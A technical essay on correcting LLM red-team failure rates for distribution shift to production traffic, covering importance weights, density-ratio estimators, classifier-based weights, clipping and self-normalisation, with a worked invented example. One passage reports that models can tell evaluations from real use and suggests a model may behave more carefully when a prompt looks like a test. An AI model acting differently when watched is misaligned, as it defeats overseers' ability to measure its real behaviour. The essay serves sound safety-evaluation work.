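# Correcting for distribution shift between red-team prompts and production traffic

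## What the correction has to estimate

Red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. Before releasing a large language model, developers have people or other models write prompts that are likely to draw out a harmful or otherwise unwanted response, and they count how often the model gives one. These prompts form the red-team set. Production traffic consists of the inputs that real users send to the released model, each together with the conversation so far. The mix of prompts differs greatly between the two sources, which statisticians call distribution shift, so the failure rate on the red-team set cannot be used as the failure rate for production traffic. Correcting for the shift means using information about both mixes to turn the red-team rate into an estimate for production traffic.

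Developers choose the make-up of a red-team set. For each harm category, the safety tests in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents an open-weight language model, used 100 conversations, 60 with a single user message and 40 with several. Three vendors supplied the conversations, all written by people, and in about half the user tries to work around the model's safety boundaries. The single-message prompts included 15 for each level of harm. Real users' requests aren't spread evenly across harm levels, so an overall rate from such a set partly reflects how the developer chose to divide it.

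Models also write red-team prompts. OpenAI built one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusal training) by instructing attacker models to break its earlier GPT models. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report for that model, OpenAI notes that the earlier models score worse on this set, as expected of the attackers' targets, and that those models' scores do not represent their performance on real traffic.

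A grader also has to decide what counts as a failure. The grader may be a person but is now usually a second language model with written instructions. Graders can define failure differently. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which tested the open-weight models GPT-OSS and Gemma, 6.10% of GPT-OSS's outputs were gibberish and almost none of Gemma's were. Counting incoherence as failure therefore raises GPT-OSS's failure rate and barely changes Gemma's. Graders also make mistakes. A weak score for hateful content in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) turned out to come from requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow.

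The correction has to estimate the deployment failure rate, which is the share of production responses that a fixed grader marks as failures. When failures are rare, the grader's errors can greatly affect this rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 production turns. A grader that wrongly flagged one acceptable response in 10,000 would add about 10 to that count, which is more than the forecast itself. OpenAI warns that its labels may be less precise for rare behaviour. Reweighting prompts does not correct these errors.

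The two rates can be far apart. GPT-5.5 produced disallowed harassment 17.8% of the time on difficult prompts taken from production data. On conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, OpenAI estimated that it did so in about 0.056% of turns, a rate roughly 320 times lower. Some published extrapolations skip the correction. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* multiplies the mean failure rate over 90 test prompts by the expected number of queries to get an expected number of incidents. This estimate is correct only if real queries have the same average failure rate as those 90 prompts.

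### The weighting identity

Let f(x) be the probability that the model fails on input x. Failure is a matter of probability because a language model ordinarily draws its response at random, so the same input may get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. This probability depends on the whole configuration, consisting of the model, its settings, any safeguards around it, and the grader. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes a similar point about published harm rates, which depend on the elicitation procedure and the scoring rule as well as on the model.

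Let P be the distribution of production traffic and Q that of the red-team set, with p(x) and q(x) the probabilities that they give to input x. The deployment failure rate is the average of f over traffic:

E_P[f] = Σ p(x) f(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing, provided that q(x) is not zero:

E_P[f] = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x) = E_Q[w f], where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

The left side is the average over traffic that the tester wants, written on the right side as an average over the red-team set the tester has. The factor w(x), called the density ratio or weight, is an input's frequency in traffic divided by its frequency in the red-team set. An input that is a thousand times rarer in traffic gets a weight of 0.001.

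The tester runs n red-team prompts and records y = 1 for a failure and y = 0 otherwise. The estimate is the sum of w(x)·y over the prompts, divided by n. Since y equals f(x) on average for each prompt, the estimate equals E_P[f] on average. This is true even if the proportions of prompts in the red-team set are very different from those in traffic.

The same identity underlies importance sampling, which draws samples from a convenient distribution and reweights them to describe another. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, used it to fit statistical models to data whose inputs follow a different distribution from the inputs to be predicted. The paper also shows that the weights become unnecessary in large samples if the fitted model has the correct form. A plain average still needs the weights however many prompts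 the tester adds, because the raw red-team rate converges to E_Q[f].

A random sample of traffic would need no weights, but it can miss rare failures, which is why a tester might start from a red-team set instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study of replayed user conversations, notes that a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The paper suggests, as future work, skewing the sample towards likely failures and then correcting for the bias. A red-team set is already a skewed sample, but nobody drew it from traffic by a known rule, so the tester has to estimate the weights, for instance from the two collections of prompts or with a classifier that separates them.

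### Overlap and covariate shift

The identity requires two things. The first is overlap, which means that every kind of input that occurs in traffic must be possible in the red-team set. (Strictly, inputs on which the model never fails may be missing, but the tester would have to know in advance which ones those are.) Where q(x) is zero and p(x) is not, the weight is undefined, and no other prompt's weight makes up for it. Kaur gives the extreme case, in which all harm occurs in a region of inputs that the test distribution almost never reaches but that makes up nearly all of deployment. The test could then find no failures even if the model fails nearly always in deployment. Without an assumption that links Q to P, finding no failures on Q puts no upper limit on the failure rate under P.

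Even when overlap holds, it can be too small to give a usable estimate. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) defines overlap as a source density of at least some fixed ε > 0 wherever the target density is positive. The weighted estimate then converges to the right answer, but when ε is small its variance is high because a few prompts carry very large weights.

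The other requirement is covariate shift, the assumption that the mix of inputs may differ between the two sources but the chance of failure on a given input is the same in both. This holds almost automatically if x contains everything the model receives, including the system prompt and all earlier turns, because the same model under the same settings then has the same f(x) whether a red-teamer or a customer typed the words. The tester does have to generate a fresh response to each prompt. A prompt may be in the set because the model failed on it once, and reusing that failure would put its estimated failure rate at 100% whatever f(x) is.

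Testers cannot weight complete inputs, because hardly any real conversation appears word for word in a red-team set, so overlap fails almost everywhere at that level of detail. They therefore reduce each input to a few features, z, such as a harm category or an embedding (a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another). The weight becomes p(z)/q(z), and the covariate-shift assumption becomes that, among inputs with the same z, the average failure rate is the same in traffic as in the red-team set. This assumption can fail because each average depends on the mix of inputs that share z, and that mix can differ between the two sources. Johansson and colleagues show that covariate shift can hold for x and fail for z, and that for arbitrary pairs of sources it is guaranteed to hold for z only when the reduction is invertible, meaning that it loses no information.

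In their small geometric example, points lie in a square, and the label depends only on whether a point is in the upper or lower half. The source data fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the target data fill the other two. If an analyst keeps only the horizontal coordinate, source and target look identical and every weight equals 1. But the points on the left are all positive in the source and all negative in the target, which no comparison of the reduced inputs would reveal.

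Inputs to a language model can have nearly the same meaning but very different failure rates. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model produce 25 rewrites of harmful queries and found that the estimated chance of a harmful output could differ from that of the original wording by several orders of magnitude. An embedding built to capture meaning would probably place such rewrites close together, and a harm category would certainly group them. If red-teamers favour wordings that elicit harmful outputs and users do not, the failure rate measured on red-team prompts within a category will be higher than the rate in traffic.

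The error may also be in the opposite direction. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. Those evaluations covered alignment and capability rather than harmful requests, so the figures apply only loosely to red-team prompts. But a model that behaves more carefully when a prompt looks like a test would fail less often on red-team prompts than on user prompts in the same category.

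Coarse features make overlap easy to obtain but the covariate shift assumption hard to believe, and fine-grained features do the reverse.

### An example with three groups

Suppose a red-team set of 10,000 prompts contains three groups: direct requests for harmful help, engineered jailbreaks, and borderline requests, which touch on a sensitive subject without clearly asking for harm. The model fails on 1,585 of the prompts, a raw failure rate of 15.85%. These numbers are invented and are the running example in later sections.

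| Group | Red-team prompts | Failures | Failure rate | Share of traffic | Weight | Failures per 100,000 production inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline requests | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 1% | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Direct harmful requests | 4,000 | 80 | 2% | 0.01% | 0.00025 | 0.2 |
| Engineered jailbreaks | 5,000 | 1,500 | 30% | 0.01% | 0.0002 | 3.0 |
| Ordinary use | 0 | none observed | unknown | 98.98% | undefined | unknown |

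Each group's weight is its share of traffic divided by its share of the red-team set. For borderline requests, that is 1% over 10%, or 0.1. Multiplying each group's failures by its weight gives 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, 80 × 0.00025 = 0.02 and 1,500 × 0.0002 = 0.3. These sum to 0.82, and dividing by the 10,000 prompts gives a weighted failure rate of 0.0082%. At that rate, a million inputs would produce 82 failures, about 1,900 times fewer than the 158,500 predicted from the raw rate.

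The weights also change which failures contribute most to the corrected figure. The five borderline failures are 0.3% of the failures the red team found, but they account for 61% of that figure, while the 1,500 successful jailbreaks account for 37%. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that the same failure rate means something very different in a rare category than in a common one.

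An estimate based on only five failures is imprecise. The exact 95% confidence interval for 5 failures in 1,000 prompts is about 0.16% to 1.16%, so the borderline contribution could be anywhere from 1.6 to 11.6 per 100,000. Thin overlap makes the estimate less stable. If the red team had written only 10 borderline prompts among its 10,000, each would have had a weight of 10. Most such sets would contain no borderline failures and give an overall estimate near 3 per 100,000, but a single failure would raise it above 100.

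The covariate shift assumption can fail here without any sign in the table. If half of the red team's borderline prompts are hard ones that the model fails 0.9% of the time, and half are easy ones that it fails 0.1% of the time, the average is the observed 0.5%. If only 5% of users' borderline requests are hard, their true average is 0.14%, and borderline requests contribute 1.4 failures per 100,000 instead of 5. Each individual prompt has the same chance of failure in both sources, but the mix of hard and easy prompts differs, and the category label hides that difference.

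Then there is the bottom row. The 8.2 is the contribution of 1.02% of traffic, and the full rate is

E_P[f] = 8.2 per 100,000 + 98.98% × (failure rate in ordinary use)

A common variant of the estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of prompts. In this example the weights sum to 102, and the result is 0.80%. This is a valid estimate of the failure rate within the three covered groups, but it would be badly wrong as a rate for all traffic. A tester can detect the missing coverage from the average weight, which is 0.0102, the covered share of traffic, and would be 1 with full overlap. Rescaling the weights to average 1 removes this check.

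The red-team data can't limit the missing term because they contain no ordinary prompts. If the model failed on one ordinary input in 10,000, ordinary use would add 9.9 failures per 100,000, more than everything the red team measured, and the total would be 18.1. By Kaur's calculation, ruling out a rate that low with 95% confidence would take 29,956 independent trials without a failure, and those trials would have to use ordinary prompts from outside the red-team set.

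## Estimating density ratios between prompt sets: a test on coding benchmarks

The weights in the three-group example came from stated shares of traffic. A tester who has only two collections of prompts must estimate the weights from the text. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, did this for coding benchmarks, which are sets of programming tasks for scoring language models. They reweighted a model's scores on one benchmark to predict its average score on another. The study includes no red-team prompts or safety failures, but it compares the predictions with the real averages, which a tester usually lacks for production traffic.

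The goal of the study was to save money. People have to write tests for each task in a new coding benchmark, and BigCodeBench, one of the benchmarks it used, needed more than 5,000. A prediction that uses only the prompts would let designers judge a set of tasks before writing any tests.

### From prompts to a predicted score

Shi and colleagues first convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. They pass the prompt through BERT, an earlier language model that represents text as vectors, and keep the vector it produces for a marker at the start of the text.

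Next they fit two probability densities, one to the embeddings of the old benchmark (the source) and one to those of the new benchmark (the target). Each density is high where that benchmark's prompts are common and low where they are rare. To fit them, the authors train two importance-weighted autoencoders, neural networks that explain an embedding x through hidden variables z. The density of x is an average over all possible values of z, which would take too long to compute. The network's encoder therefore proposes K likely values, and the estimate is

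p̂(x) = (1/K) Σ p(x, z_k) / e(z_k | x)

where e(z | x) is the probability density with which the encoder proposes z. Dividing by it corrects for the encoder's preference for some values over others, by the same identity that corrects a red-team rate. The main results use K = 10.

Each source prompt then gets the weight

w_i = p̂_target(x_i) / p̂_source(x_i)

A few of these ratios can be very large, so the method clips the weights, lowering any above the 90th percentile to the value at that percentile. It then divides each weight by the sum of all the weights. The predicted score, which can be computed without running the model on the new benchmark, is Σ w_i s_i, where s_i is the model's score on source prompt i.

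The paper proves that the estimate is correct on average by assuming overlap and applying the weighting identity. The proof uses the true densities and unclipped weights, so it doesn't cover the procedure that was tested. The paper also shows that, when the fitted densities are already close to the true ones, the prediction is off by at most the true score times the largest difference between the relative errors of the two fitted densities.

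Small relative errors are hard to achieve with 768 numbers per prompt. If the logarithm of a fitted density is off by 0.01 for each number, always in the same direction, the errors add up to 7.68 and the density is wrong by a factor of about 2,200.

### How accurate the predictions were

Shi and colleagues tested four CodeLlama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 tasks, and on a collection they call Evo, which combines the 164 tasks of HumanEval with 828 from the seven parts of EvoEval. They used each collection to predict the average score on the other.

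The main measure was CodeBLEU, which rates how closely generated code resembles a reference solution. On scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the paper reports an average absolute error of 1.1 percentage points and individual errors between 0.3 and 1.9 points. However, its text gives averages of 1.05 and 1.15 points for the two directions while its results table gives 0.8 and 1.4, and its tables are inconsistent about which model had which error.

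| Method | Average absolute error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reweighting, clipped at the 90th percentile | 1.1 |
| Linear regression | 1.7 |
| Reweighting, at the four other clipping levels tried | 2.2 to 2.8 |
| Reweighting, with mixtures of 80 Gaussians as the densities | 29.0 |

The linear regression errors suggest how much the weights helped. When predicting Evo from BigCodeBench, the errors were −0.5, −2.2, −3.4 and +0.9 points for the four models. In the other direction they were the same with the signs reversed, and a maximum-entropy model gave nearly the same eight errors. A method that ignored the prompts and reported the source's plain average would produce this pattern, because if one benchmark's average is 2.2 points below the other's, the prediction is 2.2 points too low in one direction and 2.2 points too high in the other. Shi and colleagues don't report an unweighted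 average. If its errors would have matched these, reweighting improved on it by only about 0.6 points.

Even that gain depends on the clipping level, which was chosen by comparing prediction errors at five levels. The other four all gave larger average errors than linear regression. The number of encoder proposals, K, also mattered. Average errors were about 1.1 points for K = 5 or 10 and 1.7 to 2.5 points for the other values tested. A tester correcting a red-team rate can't choose settings this way, because the true production rate is unknown.

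The measure closest to a failure rate was pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves on its first attempt. It was computed only for the 7-billion-parameter model, with errors of −2.2 and +2.1 points. These are again nearly equal and opposite, so they give little evidence that the weights had any effect. By contrast, *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts coding agents' results on unseen benchmarks from features of the tasks, without reweighting, and reports improvements over a naive baseline with confidence intervals that exclude zero.

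Some variants failed badly. Predictions using Gaussian mixtures, a standard way to fit a density, were off by at least 22 points for every model. Shortening the embeddings with a neural network layer produced errors of 26 to 41 points. Principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, worked well at 576 and 192 dimensions but gave two errors of about 10 points at 384. With both collections cut to 100 prompts, errors ranged from 5.8 to 17.3 points. The method also predicted some other properties of the code less well, with an error of up to 10.7 points for program length.

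These results do little to solve the safety problem. The two collections cover largely similar coding tasks, as the authors acknowledge, and the model's average scores on them probably differed by only a few points, whereas red-team and production failure rates can differ by a factor of hundreds. Failures are also much rarer than the outcomes in this study. An error of 1.1 percentage points is 1,100 failures per 100,000 inputs, while the three covered groups in the running example contribute 8.2, so predicting zero failures would give a smaller error. A correction for rare failures is useful only if its relative error is small, and the coding study did not test this.

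### Estimating the ratio directly

The correction uses only the ratio of the two densities, so fitting each one is unnecessary work. It is also risky because a small error in the source density can produce a very large weight, as Huang, Smola and colleagues point out in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*. Other methods estimate the ratio without fitting either density. One, covered in the next section, trains a classifier to separate the two sources. Three others are kernel mean matching, KLIEP and least-squares fitting, which *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) still lists as options for an unknown ratio.

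Kernel mean matching, which Huang and colleagues introduced, chooses weights that make the red-team set resemble traffic on average. Let x_1 to x_n be the embeddings of the red-team prompts and x′_1 to x′_m those of a sample of traffic. The method finds the weights that minimise

‖ (1/n) Σ w_i Φ(x_i) − (1/m) Σ Φ(x′_j) ‖²

with every weight between 0 and a cap B, and their average within a tolerance ε of 1. Φ turns an embedding into a long, possibly infinite list of features. Nobody has to compute this list, because the calculation needs only a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two prompts. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), where the width σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, the best weights equal the true density ratio.

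The calculation is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem, but it compares every pair of red-team prompts, which requires a table of 100 million similarities for 10,000 prompts. It also produces weights only for the prompts supplied, so the tester can't check a kernel width on held-out prompts. *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation* (Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, 2009) notes that people often set the width to the median distance between prompts, without strong justification.

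Huang and colleagues also bound the distance between the two averages when the weights are exactly right. Their bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but it grows with √(B²/n + 1/m). With n = 10,000 prompts and the cap of B = 1,000 that they used in their experiments, this factor is at least 10, which makes the bound useless because it exceeds the largest possible distance between the averages. Large ratios are a problem for the theory more generally. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much existing work assumes either that the ratio has an upper limit or that the analyst knows it exactly.

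KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, estimates a function ŵ(x) that can assign a weight to any prompt. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, build this function by adding up Gaussian kernels centred on as many as 100 traffic prompts, each multiplied by a coefficient of zero or more. If ŵ is right, multiplying the red-team density q(x) by ŵ(x) gives the traffic density p(x). KLIEP therefore minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to ŵq, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Only one term of this divergence depends on ŵ, so the task becomes

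maximise (1/m) Σ log ŵ(x′_j), subject to (1/n) Σ ŵ(x_i) = 1

The logarithm favours large weights where traffic is common, and the constraint stops the weights from growing everywhere. To choose the kernel width, the tester fits ŵ with each candidate width on part of the traffic sample and picks the width that gives the highest average log ŵ on the rest. The method works well when there are many traffic prompts, but fitting takes repeated optimisation steps.

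Least-squares fitting, which Kanamori and colleagues developed, minimises the squared difference between ŵ and the true ratio w, averaged over the red-team distribution. The true ratio is unknown, but expanding the square removes it from the part that matters:

½ E_Q[(ŵ − w)²] = ½ E_Q[ŵ²] − E_P[ŵ] + constant

The middle term follows from the weighting identity, since E_Q[ŵw] = E_P[ŵ]. Both remaining averages can come straight from the samples. In the unconstrained version, uLSIF, the coefficients have an exact solution:

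α = (H + λI)⁻¹ h

H contains the average product of each pair of kernels over the red-team prompts, h contains each kernel's average over the traffic prompts, and I is the identity matrix. The penalty λ keeps the coefficients from becoming too large, and the tester replaces any negative coefficient with zero. With 100 kernels, H has 100 rows and columns regardless of the embeddings' length. The leave-one-out error also has an exact formula, so tuning takes little compute because the tester doesn't have to refit without each prompt in turn. In Kanamori and colleagues' experiments, uLSIF was about as accurate as a logistic regression classifier and roughly five times faster, including tuning.

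Direct estimation has clear advantages over fitting the two densities separately in moderate dimensions. Sugiyama and colleagues used estimated weights to train predictors on nine datasets with 7 to 21 input features. KLIEP's weights reduced the average test error to 0.94 times the unweighted error, while weights from separately fitted densities raised it to 1.07 times. Both papers compared the methods on artificial data with 1 to 20 dimensions, and the error of separately fitted densities rose sharply with dimension.

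The artificial data are a weak guide to text embeddings, however. The source and target differed by one standard deviation in one coordinate and were identical in all the others, so their divergence was only 0.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) however many dimensions there were. Red-team prompts and user prompts may differ in hundreds of an embedding's coordinates. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) reports that ratios from a classifier typically work well when the divergence is below about 20 nats but are often severely inaccurate when it is much larger. In its one-dimensional example, an exponential increase in sample size reduced the error only linearly. The paper focuses on classifiers but argues that the problem probably extends beyond them.

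Gaussian kernels can also work poorly with high-dimensional embeddings, where most pairs of prompts can be about equally far apart. A narrow kernel then leaves each prompt with almost no neighbours, and a wide one gives nearly every prompt the same weight. Narrow kernels are a particular problem for KLIEP, because a single held-out traffic prompt far from every kernel centre makes log ŵ extremely negative.

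Testers can shorten the embeddings before estimating the ratio. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025), a study of methods for comparing language models, reduced question embeddings with PCA and applied a variant of uLSIF. It reweighted clinical-knowledge questions to represent college-medicine questions, which it describes as a moderate shift, and the comparisons closely matched those from actual college-medicine questions. *Mandoline* (2021) replaces the raw inputs with a few yes-or-no features that the user defines and estimates the ratio with a form of KLIEP. For red-team prompts, these features might record whether a message uses role play or asks for instructions. Either approach makes the ratio easier to estimate, but failure rates may then differ between prompts that share the same features.

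### Effective sample size and clipping

Even correct weights reduce precision if a few prompts carry most of the total. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted prompts that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

As *Mean Flow Policy Optimization* (2026) explains in an appendix on importance sampling, the effective sample size equals the actual number of samples when the two distributions match and falls as they diverge. In the three-group example, the weights sum to 102 and their squares to about 10.0, so the 10,000 prompts have an effective size of 102²/10.0, or about 1,040. The 1,000 borderline prompts account for 98% of the total weight. With only 10 borderline prompts, the effective size would be about 10.

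The formula uses only the weights, not where the failures occur. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) warns that its result can differ substantially from that of the exact definition, which compares the variance of the weighted estimate with that of an ordinary random sample. In the running example, taking the observed failure rates as true, the exact definition gives roughly 1,660. The two results differ because the many jailbreak failures have tiny weights and add almost no variance. The formula also gives the same answer if every weight is multiplied by 100, so its result doesn't show that 98.98% of traffic is missing.

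Clipping caps the weights to limit the influence of any one prompt. Kernel mean matching has such a cap built in. A lower cap reduces variance but adds bias. Because failures count as 1 and everything else as 0, capping correct weights can only lower the estimated failure rate on average, provided that the tester still divides by the number of prompts. This bias can make the model look safer than it is.

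*Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) attributes to Ionides a rule that caps each weight at the sum of the weights divided by √n. In the running example, the cap is 102/100, or 1.02. The largest weight is 0.1, so the rule changes nothing. With only 10 borderline prompts, it cuts their weights from 10 to 1.02. The standard deviation of their contribution falls from about 22 failures per 100,000 to 2.3, and the average contribution falls from 5 to 0.5. Clipping lowers the typical (root-mean-square) error from 22 to about 5, but it does this by nearly removing borderline requests from the estimate.

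The 90th-percentile rule from the coding study would distort the estimate much more in the original example. The 9,000th smallest weight is 0.00025, so this cap cuts every borderline weight from 0.1 to 0.00025. The contribution of the three groups falls from 8.2 to 3.2 per 100,000. If the tester then divides by the sum of the weights, as Shi and colleagues do, the result is 14.3%, close to the raw red-team rate of 15.85%. The effective sample size rises from 1,040 to about 9,880, so a tester who looked only at that number would think clipping had greatly improved the estimate.

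Pareto smoothing is a gentler alternative to a fixed cap. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a curve to the largest weights and replaces them with values from that curve, to reduce the downward bias that a cap causes. This can stabilise an estimate from a red-team set with a few very large weights, but it can't recover failures that went unobserved because the set had only a handful of borderline prompts.

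### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Self-normalisation is the variant of the estimator that gave 0.80% in the three-group example, with the sum of the weights as the divisor:

Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i

Analysts often need the self-normalised estimate because they know the weights only up to a constant factor. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) explains that this constant cancels in the self-normalised estimate but must be known to compute the unbiased one. The self-normalised estimate also always lies between 0% and 100%, while a weighted count divided by n can exceed 100%.

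The cancellation removes information that a red-team correction needs. In the running example, that information is the share of traffic the three groups cover, which is 1.02%. Without it, the result is the 0.80% failure rate within those groups instead of their 0.0082% contribution to the failure rate for all traffic. A tester who reported 0.80% as the rate for all traffic would be assuming that ordinary use fails as often as these groups, whose traffic is mostly borderline requests.

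Some ratio estimators already include this assumption before the tester divides anything. KLIEP, for instance, requires the weights to average 1 over the red-team set. If the tester applies it to the example's group labels instead of embeddings, so that prompts in different groups have no similarity, it scales the three groups' weights up by a factor of 98. The estimate is then 0.80% even if the tester divides by the number of prompts.

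Kernel mean matching with a strict constraint does worse. It must assign the missing 98.98% of traffic to the three groups, and splitting it equally among them minimises the squared mismatch. Jailbreaks then count as about a third of traffic, and the estimate is 10.7%. Huang and colleagues used a looser tolerance, (√n − 1)/√n, which is 0.99 for 10,000 prompts and would just allow the correct average weight of 0.0102. uLSIF has no such constraint and, with a very small penalty, recovers the correct weights for the covered groups.

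*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026), which uses 384-dimensional text embeddings, scales its ratios to average 1 on the training part of the source data but does not force them to average 1 on the held-out part. A held-out average far from 1 would therefore suggest that the estimated ratios don't carry over to new prompts. Checking this average would not reveal missing traffic, because the scaling hides it.

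A tester who needs self-normalisation can restore the scale by estimating the covered share from a random sample of traffic and multiplying the self-normalised estimate by it. In the example, the three groups would make up 1.02% of inputs, and 1.02% of 0.80% is again 0.0082%. This figure excludes failures from ordinary use.

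## Training a classifier to tell red-team prompts from user prompts

Most people who estimate a density ratio directly use a classifier, according to *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023). For a red-team correction, the tester pools the red-team prompts with a sample of logged user prompts and labels each prompt with its source. A classifier trained on this pool estimates d(x), the probability that prompt x came from traffic. The logged prompts don't need responses or failure labels.

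Suppose the pool contains n_P logged prompts and n_Q red-team prompts. A prompt x then appears in it about n_P·p(x) times from traffic and n_Q·q(x) times from the red team, so

d(x) = n_P p(x) / (n_P p(x) + n_Q q(x))

Dividing d by 1 − d cancels the denominator and leaves (n_P/n_Q) · p(x)/q(x). Rearranging gives the weight:

w(x) = (n_Q/n_P) · d(x) / (1 − d(x))

The fraction d/(1 − d) is the odds that the prompt came from traffic, and the factor n_Q/n_P removes the effect of how many prompts the tester happened to take from each source. With the 10,000 red-team prompts of the running example and 100,000 logged prompts, a correct classifier would give these values:

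| Group | Red-team prompts | Logged prompts | d | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline requests | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Direct harmful requests | 4,000 | 10 | 0.0025 | 0.00025 |
| Engineered jailbreaks | 5,000 | 10 | 0.0020 | 0.0002 |
| Ordinary use | 0 | 98,980 | 1 | undefined |

The weights match those calculated earlier from the traffic shares, so the corrected total is again 8.2 failures per 100,000.

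The tester usually fits the classifier by minimising the logistic loss, which adds −log d for every logged prompt and −log(1 − d) for every red-team prompt. In a group with 10 logged and 5,000 red-team prompts, the loss is lowest at d = 10/5,010, the share of prompts in the group that are logged. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* points out that this loss gives the density ratio itself, while some other classification losses give it only up to an unknown constant. A red-team correction needs that constant, because the share of traffic that the red-team prompts cover can't be calculated without it.

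Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, include the factor n_Q/n_P when they reweight test questions for language models that grade answers. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which reweights simulated consumers to resemble a firm's real customers, leaves it out and divides by the sum of the weights. Doing the same with the red team's results would give a failure rate of 0.80% instead of 0.0082%. Some training software has an option to balance the classes, which makes both sources count equally whatever their sizes. A borderline request then has d = 0.09 and the correct factor is 1, so a tester who still multiplied by 0.1 would report 0.82 failures per 100,000 instead of 8.2.

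### Calibration near zero

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that one in 100 prompts with d = 0.01 comes from traffic. Suppose the classifier gives jailbreaks d = 0.01 when the right value is 0.002. Their weight rises from 0.0002 to 0.00101, and their contribution rises from 3.0 to 15.2 failures per 100,000, which raises the total from 8.2 to about 20.

This error doesn't change the classifier's accuracy, because both values are far below 0.5 and the classifier assigns every jailbreak to the red team either way. It barely changes the logistic loss either. With perfect probabilities, the average loss over the 110,000 prompts would be about 0.0139, and the error raises it to 0.0141. But when d is small, the weight is almost proportional to it, so a fivefold error in d causes about a fivefold error in the weight. The same absolute error on borderline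 requests, d = 0.508 instead of 0.5, would add only 0.16 failures per 100,000.

Calibration this close to zero is also hard to check. If the tester holds back a tenth of the pool, it will contain about 501 jailbreaks. If d = 0.01 were right, about five of them would come from traffic, but on average only one will. A count of one or zero would still occur about 4% of the time if 0.01 were right, so the check gives only moderate evidence of an error. Even a perfect fitting method would be limited by having only 10 logged jailbreaks. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 10 is about 4.8 to 18.4, so the jailbreak contribution could be between 1.4 and 5.5 per 100,000, before accounting for uncertainty in the failure rate.

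Errors in d can be worse near 1, though the running example has no red-team prompts there. A red-team prompt with d = 0.99 has a weight of 9.9. If the model fails on it, the failure adds 99 per 100,000 to the estimate, compared with 9 per 100,000 at d = 0.9.

A flexible classifier can also memorise its training prompts. It then gives the red-team prompts values of d that are too low, which makes the corrected failure rate too low. To avoid this, the tester can train the classifier on one part of the data and compute weights for another. Afrin and Shihab did not do this because each classifier had only 24 source and 16 target questions, a limitation they disclose.

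Afrin and Shihab also warn against drawing strong conclusions when estimated weights give a wrong answer. The outcome may depend on the source even for identical inputs, the two sources may not overlap, the estimated ratio may be wrong, or there may be too little data. To separate these causes, they used their graders' records to build artificial shifts with known answers. In one, answers with below-median scores were correct 75% of the time and those with higher scores 25% of the time, and the source and target data were skewed towards opposite ends of the score range. A working method should come close to the result with exact weights and clearly beat no weighting. Their implementation passed these tests, and they traced its failure on real tasks to the text features, which were counts of words and word pairs.

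A red-team tester can run a similar check by drawing mock traffic from the red-team set in known proportions. The tester knows the mock traffic's failure rate and can see whether the classifier recovers it. This tests the code and the classifier's calibration, but real traffic may still violate the assumptions.

### An advertising study checked against live results

*Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used classifier weights to predict how often people would click on ads, and compared some of the predictions with live click rates. Meta wanted to compare several new ranking policies (rules for choosing which ad to show a user) without trying each one on users. Its logs record how people responded to the ads that the current policy chose. A new policy would often choose different ads, and the logs don't show whether users would have clicked on those.

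The authors ran each candidate policy on the logged users to find out which ads it would have chosen. They then trained one classifier to identify which policy had produced a given pair of user and ad. It has a label for the current policy, numbered 0, and one for each of the N candidates, with equal numbers of examples per label. The weight for candidate j is therefore a ratio of two of the classifier's probabilities, with no correction for sample size:

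w_j(z) = c(j | z) / c(0 | z)

where z is the pair and c(j | z) is the probability that policy j produced it.

They used the weights in several ways. The simplest method multiplies each logged click by its weight and averages the results, as in the red-team correction. Another method trains a model to predict clicks and applies it to the ads that the candidate would have shown. Its weighted version weights each logged pair in training by the average of the candidates' ratios, so pairs that are common under the candidates count more. The doubly robust method corrects the model's predictions by adding the weighted average of its errors on logged clicks.

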